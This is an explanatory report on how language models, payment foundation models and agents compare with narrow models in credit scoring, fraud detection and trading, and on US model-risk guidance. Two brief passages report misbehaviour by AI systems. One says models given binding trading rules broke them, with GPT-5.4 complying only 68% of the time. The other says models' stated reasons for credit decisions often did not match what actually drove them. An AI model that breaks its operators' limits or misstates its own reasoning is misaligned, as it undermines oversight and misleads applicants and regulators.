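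Language models do better when there are few past cases. A lender launching a new product, or lending to large companies that rarely default, may have only a few hundred useful ones. In *BoostLLM* (2026), a small language model trained on 128 labelled examples averaged 79.1 across nine datasets, against 78.5 for XGBoost. On the one credit-risk dataset, XGBoost scored slightly higher, 71.1 to 70.1. But the language model in this test was also trained on the task, and a model that a lender trains only to score loans is a specialized system, even if it began as a general-purpose one.

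Repeatability depends on the model. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) sent language models the same financial requests many times, with randomness set to zero. Two small models always gave identical answers, but GPT-OSS-120B, a larger one, did so only 12.5% of the time. One of the two consistent models was a version of Qwen 2.5 7B, which was also among the models that performed worse than LightGBM on the LendingClub loans.

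Vendors also sell fast "decision models", which return a choice and a probability instead of text. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested one of them, Jev 1.14, on 50 questions, sending each question twice. The model made the same choice both times on each question, but its full output was identical for only 36% of them, and the probability moved by as much as seven percentage points. The questions involved judging written answers, not loans, but a shift of that size in a credit score could turn an approval into a refusal.

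Unstable scores also make it harder to check whether a model treats two groups fairly. The lender has to change one fact about an applicant and see whether the score moves, but an unstable score may move even when the facts stay the same.

### Large models trained on payments

Several payment companies and banks have used the methods behind language models to train models on payment records. Many of these models learn by predicting a customer's next payment, much as a language model learns by predicting the next word. The company or bank then adapts the model to a particular job, such as detecting fraud.

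The online payment processor Stripe trained such a model on tens of billions of transactions. Gautam Kedia, Stripe's head of applied machine learning, told The Stack that payments resemble language in some ways and are "extremely unlike language" in others. Stripe first used the model against card testing, in which fraudsters try stolen card numbers to see which still work. Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model* reports that the detection rate rose from 59% to 97%. This seems to be the 64% improvement Stripe announced for attacks on large businesses, since 97 is 64% more than 59.

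Visa has described two models, one in *TransactionGPT* (2025) and the other in *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025). The digital bank Nubank describes its model, nuFormer, in *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025). Revolut, another digital bank, trained its model on 24 billion events, including payments, trades and taps in its app, from 26 million customers, according to *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026).

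| Model | Task | Result against the company's existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe's payments model | Card testing at large businesses | Detection rate up from 59% to 97% |
| Visa's TransactionGPT | Anomalous payments | 22% better on a private measure |
| Visa's TREASURE | Abnormal behaviour | 111% better |
| Nubank's nuFormer | Credit default | AUC 1.25% higher |
| Revolut's PRAGMA | Credit default | AUC 12.4% higher |
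| Revolut's PRAGMA | Fraud | 65% more fraud caught, with 17% higher precision |
| Revolut's PRAGMA | Money laundering | 47% worse |

The companies chose their own measures and baselines, so their results are not comparable. A large gain may only mean that the old model was weak. Nubank's small gain is the most convincing, because its baseline was a LightGBM model with 291 facts about each customer and 203 million rows of training data. The bank now uses nuFormer for more than 100 million customers, and says the gain was about three times what it normally needs for a material business benefit.

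Revolut's PRAGMA model failed on money laundering because launderers move money through networks of accounts, and PRAGMA processes each customer's history separately. The older model also uses links between customers.

The new models also work better with the old hand-made columns. Versions of TransactionGPT without them did about 90% worse than Visa's existing model at detecting anomalies. At Nubank, a version given only transactions did worse than one given only tabular data, and a version given both did best.

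TabPFN, from Prior Labs, is general in a different way. It trains on artificial tables. When a user gives it a table of real past cases and a new row, it predicts the row's missing outcome without further training. In *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs reports that this version ranks first on several standard benchmarks. But conventional neural networks, tuned for each dataset, still did better on large tables and on tests that use earlier cases to predict later ones. Lenders always predict later cases from earlier ones, and Nubank's training table has about 200 times as many rows as TabPFN can take. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) adds that real borrowers' data may differ from the artificial tables, which could make the predicted probabilities less well calibrated.

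All these models are general only in the predictions they can make. They take in payments or tables and return numbers, but they can't follow a written instruction, look something up or decide what to do next. When Nubank moved from LightGBM to nuFormer, it replaced one specialized system with another. Braithwaite and colleagues tried using Qwen3, a general language model, inside nuFormer, but this version did slightly worse and took four to nine times as long to train. Visa got better results by adding a language model's descriptions of types of shop to TransactionGPT, which helped raise its gain from 19% to 22%.

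These models could still replace many narrower ones. Visa runs more than 100 machine-learning models, and a shared model could do the work of several. Maintenance would be simpler, but a flaw in the shared model could affect fraud checks, credit decisions and recommendations at the same time.

### Price and speed

Cost used to be a strong argument against using a language model for every payment, but large drops in model prices have weakened it. Epoch AI's figures put the cost of answering a PhD-level science question at $0.0004 by mid-2026. At that price, ten billion fraud checks would cost $4 million, which a large card network could easily afford. A lender with a million applications a year would pay $400.

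The best models still cost much more than that. *VRLLM* used only 10,000 transactions because of the fees. A customer's history can also make the prompt long. Braithwaite and colleagues estimate that one payment takes about 55 tokens in plain text, so 500 payments would take 27,500. If each answer cost one cent, ten billion answers would cost $100 million. A card network might pay that if the model stopped enough additional fraud, but on the evidence so far it would stop less than a narrow model does.

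Speed is a harder limit for card payments. Visa compared a version of TransactionGPT with Llama 2 7B, a language model from 2023, after training both to predict what type of shop a customer would use next. TransactionGPT was more accurate and took 0.27 milliseconds per prediction, while Llama took 84.9 milliseconds. Llama would need most of the available tenth of a second to produce a one-word answer. An agent that looks up records and reasons about them takes seconds or minutes, so it can investigate a payment that the fraud model has stopped, but it can't decide whether to stop a payment while the customer waits.

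TabPFN has had the same difficulty. *Beyond Foundation Models* (Chistyakov, Sergazinov and Babenko, 2026) describes a way to choose better settings for LightGBM. With those settings, LightGBM ranked slightly above TabPFN-3 in accuracy and scored a row in 4.4 milliseconds, compared with 243 to 3,308 milliseconds for TabPFN-3. The gap is narrowing, since TabPFN-3.5 is more accurate and has a fast version that runs at about three times the speed of TabPFN-3.

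Credit scoring is less urgent than fraud detection because a loan applicant can wait. Nubank scores all its customers in a daily batch that takes about five hours on 60 GPUs. Narrow models persist in credit more because lenders must explain refusals than because the models are fast.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a US lender that turns down a consumer to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to send this notice. It can't just say that the applicant fell short of the minimum score. The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to reflect the factors the lender actually scored, and advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. Declining a single card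 payment at the point of sale does not normally trigger this duty, so the duty affects credit models much more than fraud models.

Logistic regression makes the reasons easy to find. Under the commentary, a lender can identify them by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. In the earlier example, if those people had no recent missed payments and plenty of unused credit, the letter would list the missed payment first and the nearly full card second.

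Explaining a boosted-tree prediction takes an extra calculation, because the effect of one fact depends on the others. Many lenders and researchers use Shapley values. The calculation starts from the average prediction and adds the applicant's facts one at a time, recording how much each one changes the prediction. It repeats this in different orders and averages each fact's effect. These average effects add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction. The version for trees is efficient enough for a lender to run on every refusal.

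The same calculation works on a language model. AlMarri and colleagues needed about 440 calls to the model for each borrower. At 0.04 cents per call, that would cost about 18 cents, which a lender could afford. But they kept the number of calls down by using only four orders, which gives a rough estimate. If the model's answers vary from one run to the next, some of the measured influence is noise.

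Asking the model for its reasons would take much less computation, but AlMarri and colleagues found that the stated reasons often did not match the calculated influences. A well-written letter based on the stated reasons could cite the applicant's income when the interest rate had mattered more, which could break the law.

A language model is safer when it only puts the calculated reasons into words, as at OCBC. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?* (2026) tested several models on this task with 500 loans. Every output that followed the required format kept the factors in the right order.

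Scores from the new payment models are hard to explain to applicants. nuFormer condenses a customer's transactions into a long list of unnamed numbers, which a lender can't give an applicant as reasons for a decision. The lender would have to trace the score back to particular payments and describe the pattern in terms the applicant can understand, such as frequent cash withdrawals just before payday. Nubank's customers are mostly in Brazil, and Revolut has published only offline tests, so there is little public evidence on whether such explanations would satisfy a US examiner. Lenders in the EU, where scoring people's credit counts as a high-risk use of AI, also have to consider how well they can explain a model.

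The duty therefore favours models whose inputs are easy to name, but it doesn't require the simplest model. Lenders can use boosted trees, and they could use a language model if they were able to show which factors drove each refusal. So far, using a language model would take more work and produce a less accurate score.

### What agents do around the score

A credit model can use only the data in its table, which someone has to enter. A small business applying for a loan may send tax returns, bank statements and a lease. An agent can request missing documents, extract the figures and compare them. It can then run the credit model and draft a memo for the credit officer, as the agents Anthropic released for credit memos are meant to do. *CredWise* (2026) describes such a design, in which the prediction model is one part of a workflow that also collects evidence for the decision.

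An agent that only reads documents can still change who gets a loan. If it reads an income of $64,000 as $46,000, the credit model will produce the wrong score. The agent may also extract different figures from the same documents each time it reads them. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (2026) repeatedly gave 14 commercial set-ups the same documents and questions, and 12 of them changed at least one conclusion. Those questions required more judgement than copying an income does, but some lending questions also require judgement, such as which of a business's earnings are likely to continue. A lender can limit the damage by saving the extracted figures with the documents and asking the applicant to confirm the figures.

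Agents can also help improve the model. A coding agent could read the descriptions of a bank's data, propose a new column, such as the share of income a customer spends in the week after payday, and test whether it improves predictions. A good column can strongly influence a model's output. In the fraud model from *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, the number of different people who had sent money to an account had about 30 times as much influence as the strongest of 64 automatically generated numbers describing the account's place in the payment network.

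This is close to rebuilding, except that the bank may be improving its own model instead of dropping a vendor's. Agents make it easy to try too many ideas. If an agent tests 500 useless columns and each has a 5% chance of looking useful by luck, about 25 will pass. The bank needs a separate set of later cases to catch them. It also has to check whether a new column is a stand-in for a trait it is not allowed to use, such as race or sex.

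An agent could respond to fraud faster than a bank can retrain its model. *Patching the Blind Spots* (2026) proposes having a language model write extra rules on top of an existing fraud detector, which stays the same. Staff can remove a rule if it blocks too many honest customers. Ordinary software can then apply the rules within a tenth of a second, without running a language model.

Payment models may eventually reduce the need for agents to invent data columns. Nubank found that accuracy did not fall when it dropped 90% of the hand-made transaction columns that its payment model, nuFormer, had made redundant. Agents and people would still have to do work such as reading a lease or finding a missing tax return.

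## Trading: language-model traders and the bots that banks build

Traders have less useful data to learn from than lenders with millions of old loans. Most short-term price movements are noise, and a pattern that once made money tends to fade as other traders discover it. Since 2025, researchers have let language models trade in several public experiments, and so far the results look more like luck than skill. Banks also use these models to write trading software.

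### Four jobs in trading

A trade starts with an idea about which prices will rise or fall. Some programs follow an old rule and buy a share when its average price over the past few weeks climbs above its average over the past few months. Others forecast prices with a statistical model fitted to past prices. They may run once a day or many times a second, depending on how long the fund plans to hold what it buys.

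The fund then has to decide how much to buy. Risk software estimates how far each price usually moves, and can update its estimates for a whole portfolio in seconds. If a fund wants each holding to gain or lose about $10,000 on a typical day, it can own $1 million of a stock that moves 1% a day, but only $250,000 of one that moves 4%.

The next step is to execute the order. A large order can push the price up before the fund has finished buying, so an execution algorithm splits it into small pieces and chooses when and where to send each one. *Wheels in motion* (Parsons, 2026) reports that the US fund manager AllianceBernstein has fully automated this step for currencies and claims that this saves time and money. Other funds automate only orders up to a certain size. *The Electronification Journey* (The Finance Hive, 2025), a set of notes from a traders' meeting, puts the limit at 70 million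 for some currency pairs and closer to 40 million for others. Traders still talk to a bank about larger or more sensitive orders.

A bank that trades with clients also has to quote them prices. Its pricing engine adjusts the market rate for the bank's own position and the size of the trade. Barclays streams currency prices to clients and answers requests for quotes, where a client asks the price for a particular amount. At most banks, pricing engines and execution algorithms already use machine learning, according to *Can AI be the great equaliser in e-FX?*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net.

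Execution and quoting software reacts within milliseconds, and the fastest trading firms react in millionths of a second. BNP Paribas's ALiX gives clients live commentary on their orders and can react to over 100,000 data points a second, according to the bank's announcement on FF News. A language model that takes several seconds to answer can't keep a live quote up to date. But it has time to pick shares that a fund will hold for days or weeks, and most of the experiments have tested this kind of trading.

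### Language models with trading accounts

The best-known experiment is Alpha Arena, run by the research company Nof1. The company gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid, using only numerical data and without human intervention, according to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*.

Other researchers used simulated accounts. *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replayed four months of past prices and let 13 models trade 20 large US stocks once a day. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) used live prices. Its 21 models traded 15 US stocks and also used Polymarket, a prediction market, to bet on questions such as whether the US would enter a recession.

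In 2026 the University of Hong Kong ran a similar test in which ten newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, traded currencies, precious metals and a US share index (HKU Business School, *Testing AI in the Real World*, 2026).

| Test | Period | Starting money | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena | October 18 to November 3, 2025 | $10,000 | +22% | −59% |
| StockBench | March 3 to June 30, 2025 | $100,000 | +2.5% | −2.8% |
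| LiveTradeBench, US shares | August 18 to October 24, 2025 | – | +6.3% | +1.8% |
| LiveTradeBench, Polymarket | August 18 to October 24, 2025 | – | +20.5% | −57.6% |
| Hong Kong test | Six weeks from April 2026 | $100,000 | +9.9% | −15.1% |

The Alpha Arena figures come from final balances shared by Nof1's founder and reported in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Only Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek made a profit, and the six accounts together shrank from $60,000 to about $42,300. The contest's website showed larger losses. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* puts GPT-5's loss at more than 62%.

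StockBench compares the models with a passive investor, who would have earned 0.4% by splitting the money equally among the 20 shares and then doing nothing. According to the paper's abstract, most models struggled to beat this, but eight of the 13 earned more in its results table. Their lead was small. Kimi-K2 beat the passive investor by 1.5 percentage points, less than the 1.7-point standard deviation of its own return across repeated runs. The simulation also had no trading costs, which favours a model that trades often.

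LiveTradeBench's results table has no such comparison. The S&P 500 rose about 5% over the same weeks, so the best model, GPT-4.1, beat the market by about one percentage point, and most of the others did worse than the market. Yu and colleagues also applied each decision late to test whether the models' timing mattered. A two-day delay made almost no difference to returns on shares, which suggests that the models could predict little about the next two days. Delays reduced returns more on Polymarket, where prices react sharply to news. But GPT-4.1 lost 34% there, and only four of the 21 models made money.

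Results from 2026 are no more consistent. In *LiveMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had five models trade US shares and cryptocurrencies with simulated money from April 13 to May 13, making decisions every four hours. In the version that gave the models trading rules, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest return, 5.8%. At around the same time, it came last in Hong Kong, losing 15.1%.

*When Agents Trade* (2025) compared several agent designs (the software around the model) in live markets and found that the choice of design changed the results more than the choice of language model. A poor result may therefore reflect a poor design, and models released since these tests may also trade better.

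### Luck over six weeks

Six weeks of trading can prove little about a trader's skill. Suppose luck alone typically moves a trader's yearly return by 20 percentage points. Its effect grows with the square root of time, so over six weeks it moves the return by about 20 × √(6/52) ≈ 7 points. If ten traders have no skill and their luck is independent, the best of them can expect to finish about 10% ahead. Qwen, the best model in the Hong Kong results, finished 9.9% ahead, so luck alone could explain its result.

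A trader whose skill adds five points a year would gain only 0.6 points from it in six weeks. Such a trader would need about 64 years of results for the average lead to reach twice the typical effect of luck. A fund can shorten that time by making many independent trades, which is one reason fast trading firms can tell more quickly whether a strategy works.

Researchers can get more data by replaying past markets, as StockBench did. But a language model may have been trained on text about the period it is supposed to predict.

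### Trading on remembered prices

Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5 how Apple's shares had moved in 2021, without letting it search, and it described the trend correctly. A test that had GPT-5 trade Apple shares using 2021 prices would therefore partly measure its memory.

Memorizing even a little of the past can greatly inflate a model's test results. Suppose a share starts a past year at $100, rises 10% in each of six months and falls 10% in each of the other six. An investor who holds it all year ends with $94. Now suppose a model has memorized two of the bad months from later newspaper coverage. It sells before each one and buys back when the month ends. It finishes with $116, so the test shows a 16% gain instead of a 6% loss. The model has forecast nothing, and its memory of those months won't help it trade next year.

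StockBench reduces the problem by testing models on a period that starts after their training data ended. Other researchers hide company names and dates, but a model might still recognize a famous crash from the pattern of prices.

The results in a JPMorgan research note from July 2026 could reflect this error. The note describes eight agents, built on OpenAI and Anthropic models, that sort market conditions into four types and move money between investments accordingly. In a replay of about two decades, all eight beat a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds after adjusting for risk, Almazora reports. The best added 0.7 percentage points a year. Avoiding a single 13% fall in 20 years would produce the same gain. A 60/40 portfolio lost more than that in 2008, a year covered extensively in the training data of any current language model.

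### Twenty years of shares, including the failures

The choice of shares and dates can also make a strategy look better than it is. A researcher who tests a strategy on Tesla and Amazon has picked two companies that are now known to have done well. Starting from today's S&P 500 has the same flaw, because companies that went bankrupt or shrank have dropped out of the index. Trying many periods and publishing the best one exaggerates the results further.

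*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that published tests of language-model traders were often narrow. One trader, FinMem, was tested on five shares over six months, and another, TradingAgents, on three shares over three months. The number of shares can change the result. In the StockBench test, the model Kimi-K2 lost 4.6% when it could trade five shares, gained 3.2% with ten and lost 0.5% with 30.

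Li, Kim and colleagues first reran FinMem on the dates its developers had used. The developers had reported a 62% gain on Tesla, but in the rerun FinMem gained 20% with one OpenAI model and 5% with another. Both results beat holding Tesla shares, which lost 20%. On Microsoft, holding the shares earned 21%, more than FinMem did with either model.

They then tested FinMem and a second language-model trader, FinAgent, on data from 2004 to 2024. They drew shares from the companies in the S&P 500 at each point in time, including those that later left the stock market. The table shows results for shares chosen at random. The Sharpe ratio is the return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return varies, so a higher ratio means more return for the risk.

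| Strategy | Average yearly return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 |
| ARIMA, a traditional statistical forecast | 6.9% | 0.26 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 |

In a test limited to shares that had recently risen strongly, FinAgent earned 14% a year, against 10% for buying and holding, but its Sharpe ratio was only 0.10, against 0.38 for buying and holding. FinAgent and FinMem both tended to take too little risk when the market rose and too much when it fell, and FinMem also spent heavily on commissions.

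The agents did worse than a passive investor even though the underlying models' training data may have covered much of this period, which should have helped them. That makes the result more convincing, but it covers only two agents, running on models such as GPT-4o that are now more than two years old. No test so far has combined a current model, a long period and prices that the model's training data can't have covered. Such a test would have to wait until several years after the model's release, and by then newer models will have replaced it.

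### Bots that Claude writes

Claude Opus 4.6 was among the models that made substantial losses in the Hong Kong currency test. But banks' currency desks were excited when Anthropic released the model in February, because it was good at writing code. A senior currency trader at a regional bank told Risk.net that Claude's code was almost ready for production. Without it, a regional bank might need a team of specialists for several weeks to add a new feature to a pricing engine.

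*Next-gen FX* (Parsons, 2026) reports that by November banks were using Claude and similar models to build bots that answer requests for quotes quickly and analyse clients' trading in more depth. The banks it mentions include Barclays, BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and UBS.

Suppose a client asks several banks for a price on €10 million. A quoting bot has to read the request, check the client's credit limit, fetch the market rate, add a margin and reply before the client accepts another bank's price. Claude can write the code for each step, and once the bank's staff have tested it, the bot can run without Claude.

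This is an example of rebuilding. A regional bank that rents its pricing software could use such a bot to drop the vendor. A large bank has probably written much of its software already, so the new code may only replace the bank's older code.

Having the agent quote prices directly would be risky even if its errors were small and random. Suppose half its quotes are 0.02% too favourable to the client and half are 0.02% too unfavourable. The average is right, but a client who compares several banks accepts the favourable quotes and rejects the others, so the bank gives away €2,000 on each €10 million trade it wins. A related problem is that some clients trade just before the price moves against the bank. Bots that analyse clients can look for this pattern, and the bank can then quote those clients a wider margin.

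Language models are still used where the input is ordinary writing. Barclays runs 120,000 client emails a day through Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026). Currency traders arrange many large trades by chat, and The Finance Hive reports that these conversations leave the biggest gaps in funds' records of what their trades cost. A language model could turn the messages into records without making any trading decisions.

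Cheaper code could help small banks catch up with large ones. But large banks have the same coding agents and more data to use them on, so the gap could also widen. Large banks have moved more slowly so far because they require longer checks before changing a trading system.

Traders don't expect agents to take over soon. Those who spoke to St. Clair (2026) for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* cited the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but some banks' policies are consistent with their view. Morgan Stanley says its wealth-management agents will not have autonomy over portfolio decisions.

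### What a trading algorithm has to pass

In August 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital made more than four million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million. Its engineers had failed to update one of eight servers, which still contained old code. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5).

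This rule applies to brokers that send orders to US stock exchanges and similar venues, for themselves or for clients. Their systems must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes, such as duplicates or orders with an implausible price or size. In general, the broker has to control these checks itself, so if a hedge fund's agent sends orders through a broker, the broker can't rely on the fund's assurance that the agent won't send such orders.

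EU rules from 2017 also cover the algorithm itself. A firm has to test it in an environment separate from the live market before first use and before any substantial update. The tests should show that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and can cope with stressed markets. The firm then introduces it with limits, such as caps on the size and number of its orders. It must monitor trading in real time and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithm works, so a bank can't accept code from Claude that nobody there has studied.

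As with sanctions screening, fixed code suits these rules because a tester can replay old data and expect the same result. Engineers can also replay the data after correcting a faulty line to see whether the correction worked. Knight's failure shows that fixed code can still be dangerous, but investigators worked out exactly what had happened.

An agent's answers can vary, so passing such a test proves less. If the supplier updates the model, the firm must also decide whether the change is a substantial update to its algorithm that requires new tests. An agent may also not follow its instructions. Zhao and colleagues gave their models binding trading rules and used a program to check compliance. GPT-5.4's pass rate was only 68%, but it earned almost as much as DeepSeek-V3.2, the most profitable model, so a firm that judged it by its profits would have missed the problem.

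Neither set of rules bans agents from trading. A firm can put ordinary software between the agent and the market to block any order that breaks a limit. This works well for a single enormous order but less well for many small bad ones. Suppose the software allows orders of up to $1 million at prices within 5% of the market. An agent that repeatedly pays 4% too much would pass both checks and lose $40,000 on each full-sized order. After 100 such orders it would have lost $4 million, unless a limit on total trading or losses stopped it first. Several agents built on the same model could also make the same mistake at the same time.

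Rule 15c3-5 and the EU testing rules do not cover spot currency trades, in which the two sides exchange currencies almost immediately. Risk.net reports that some currency desks therefore believe they have more leeway to use AI in developing their models. For shares, a coding agent may be able to produce a new version of an algorithm every day, but the bank may need much longer to test each version properly.

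## US model-risk guidance and the exemption for agents

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7 in April 2011. It became the main guidance for US banks' credit scores and other models, apart from trading algorithms, which have their own testing rules. On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with guidance that does not cover generative AI or agents. As a result, banks get more federal advice on testing a narrow credit model than on testing an agent that reads loan applications.

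### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The regulators wanted each bank to keep an inventory of its models, document them well enough for a newcomer to understand, and review each one at least once a year. They also wanted independent validation of each model's design and results, even if the bank bought the model from a vendor.

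The guidance set no minimum bank size, according to the consultancy Management Solutions (2026). Some small banks thought the yearly review required a full validation every year. The OCC later corrected this misreading for community banks, and *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* describes the correction as the first step in a wider review of the agency's model-risk framework.

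Language models fit SR 11-7 badly. A bank that rents one can't study its design or training data, because the supplier keeps them secret. Comparing outputs with outcomes is also hard, since an output such as a request for a missing passport contains no prediction to check. Validation covered a model's intended use, but a bank may use one agent for dozens of tasks. If a validation takes four months and the supplier releases a new model every three, the validated version will be out of date before the validation is finished.

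It was unclear whether SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance, covered agents, because they mostly produce text rather than quantitative estimates. A cautious bank would have validated them anyway. On April 1, 2026, RiskTemplate's anonymous *AI Model Risk Management Checklist* (2026) said that the guidance dated from a time of credit scorecards and interest-rate calculators, but that examiners still used it to assess AI. It warned that banks that had not updated their practices since 2020 were "walking into exam findings". The regulators withdrew the guidance on April 17.

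There is little public evidence of how much SR 11-7 slowed banks. By the time regulators withdrew it, Anthropic's engineers had been working inside Goldman Sachs for about eight months. The guidance may have made that project slower or more cautious, but did not prevent it.

### The April 2026 replacement

The Federal Reserve issued the new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. The guidance still defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, but the method must now be "complex" and rest on statistical, economic or financial theory. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as a sum in a spreadsheet, and fixed rule-based software with no such theory behind its design or use.

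A footnote in the US model-risk guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the same footnote, banks are to use their general risk management and governance practices to decide what controls such tools need. A bank therefore still needs controls on an agent, but it has to decide for itself which ones are enough.

The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and few US banks are that large. A smaller bank may still need it if it relies on many complex models or does business outside ordinary community banking.

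Large banks can also oversee immaterial models less closely than before. A model's materiality depends on its purpose and on how much business relies on it. A bank might decide that a model forecasting the number of visitors to its branches is immaterial, and only keep a record of it and monitor its performance. A model that sets the terms of $20 billion in mortgages would need thorough validation. In urgent cases, the bank can start using a model before it finishes validation, with tighter limits or closer monitoring.

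The guidance also states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner therefore can't fault a bank merely for keeping an incomplete inventory of its models, but could act if a badly tested credit model led the bank to make loans that threatened its solvency.

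Narrow models lost some of their detailed guidance too. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency also withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The guidance that agents are exempt from is now shorter, and banks are freer to depart from it, so the exemption matters less than it would have under SR 11-7.

### Three tools in one bank

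Suppose a bank with $50 billion in assets uses a statistical credit score, a rule-based sanctions screen, and an AI agent that helps onboard new clients.

| Tool | Typical output | Under the April guidance | What the bank still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | A 4% chance of default | Covered as a model | Give lawful reasons for refusing consumers credit |
| Sanctions screen | An alert, or no alert | Not a model | Comply with sanctions law |
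| Onboarding agent | A request for a missing document | Excluded as agentic AI | Identify its clients, and choose suitable controls for the agent |

The guidance covers only the credit score, although a mistake by either of the other tools could be just as serious. If the screen misses a sanctioned owner, the bank may break the law with a single payment.

A small change in how a bank screens names can turn a rule into a model. One way to compare two names is to count the letters that must be changed, added or removed to turn one into the other. "Petrov" becomes "Petroff" if one letter changes and another is added, so the distance is two. A screen that raises an alert at any distance of two or less follows a fixed rule and falls outside the guidance. If the vendor replaces the count with a trained model that estimates the probability that two names belong to the same person, the screen probably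 becomes a model under the guidance. If the bank instead replaces the fixed-rule screen with an agent, the screening stays outside the guidance.

The exemption is harder to apply when an agent supplies inputs to a covered model, because some of the agent's work can then come under scrutiny. Suppose an agent reads an applicant's income from a tax return and passes it to a credit-scoring model. The guidance excludes the agent, but the quality of a model's inputs is part of the model's risk. Anyone validating the scoring model therefore has a good reason to check how often the agent misreads an income.

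If the bank instead uses a coding agent to rebuild its credit score, the guidance covers the new score but not the agent. If the agent writes a new rule-based sanctions screen, the guidance covers neither.

The exemption has its oddest result when an agent replaces a specialized model. If a bank switched off its credit-scoring model and asked an agent for each applicant's chance of default, it would get the same kind of number for the same decision. But the guidance would no longer cover the tool, even though the agent is harder to validate.

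### Whether the exemption favours agents

Of the three tools, the exemption reduces the bank's burden only if an agent replaces the credit score. In the tests on default prediction, general language models did worse than narrow models trained on past loans, and lenders find it harder to extract lawful reasons for a refusal from the language models. The exemption is therefore most useful to a bank in a job that agents do badly. Replacing the sanctions screen with an agent would not reduce the burden, because the guidance does not apply to the screen.

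The exemption could matter more for new projects. Suppose the bank wants to rank its money-laundering alerts so that analysts see the worst ones first. The guidance would cover a boosted-tree model but not an agent ranking the same alerts. A manager in a hurry might choose the agent for that reason, even if the boosted-tree model were more accurate.

But the exemption may not save much. The illustrative bank in the discussion of Goldman's costs paid $5 million up front to save $2.5 million a year, so it recovered its money in two years. If $1.5 million of the $5 million was for validation, and a third of that validation served only to satisfy examiners, the exemption would save $0.5 million and shorten the payback period to 1.8 years. If the bank's lawyers delayed the project for six months because they weren't sure what examiners would accept, the bank would lose $1.25 million in savings.

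Some commentators think the exemption's main effect is this kind of uncertainty. A column in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, argues that the regulators have left bankers to sort out the problems of agents on their own. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, adds that banks still have to deal with the risks. A bank can show an examiner that it followed the guidance for a credit model, but for an agent it has to defend a standard it wrote itself. One safe option is to validate the agent as if the guidance applied, though the exemption then saves the bank no work.

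In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC also finalized standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks (Sanneh 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Under these standards, examiners should pay less attention to concerns about process and documentation (Law360, *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*), so a bank with thin paperwork on an agent faces less risk of criticism from examiners than it did under SR 11-7. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has argued that low-risk uses of AI should get lighter oversight (Campbell 2026, *Bowman*).

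A bank that plans to use an agent for five years can't be sure this approach will last, since new officials could tighten the standards again. It may also worry about lawsuits. According to a Gallagher Re and MIT report cited in the American Banker column, US lawsuits related to generative AI rose 978% between 2021 and 2025, and standard insurance policies leave significant gaps. The rise started from a very low base, because few companies used generative AI in 2021.

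The public cases don't show a large effect in either direction. Goldman began its project under SR 11-7 and layered its agents on top of rule-based systems, and banks have mostly continued to do the same since April. Nobody has published a count of agent projects that banks dropped or sped up because of model-risk guidance. The exemption probably helps most with low-stakes tasks, such as drafting internal memos, where a full validation would have cost more than the mistakes it prevented. In high-stakes work, other laws still apply and banks still fear losses.

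### What OCC examiners may ask about "super intelligence"

In a May 2026 report, the OCC warned that AI was making cyberattacks on banks faster and more sophisticated. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) took the report as a sign that guidance on managing AI would follow. On November 4, the agency issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which contains a framework for OCC examiners. According to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026), the OCC called it the first guidance of its kind.

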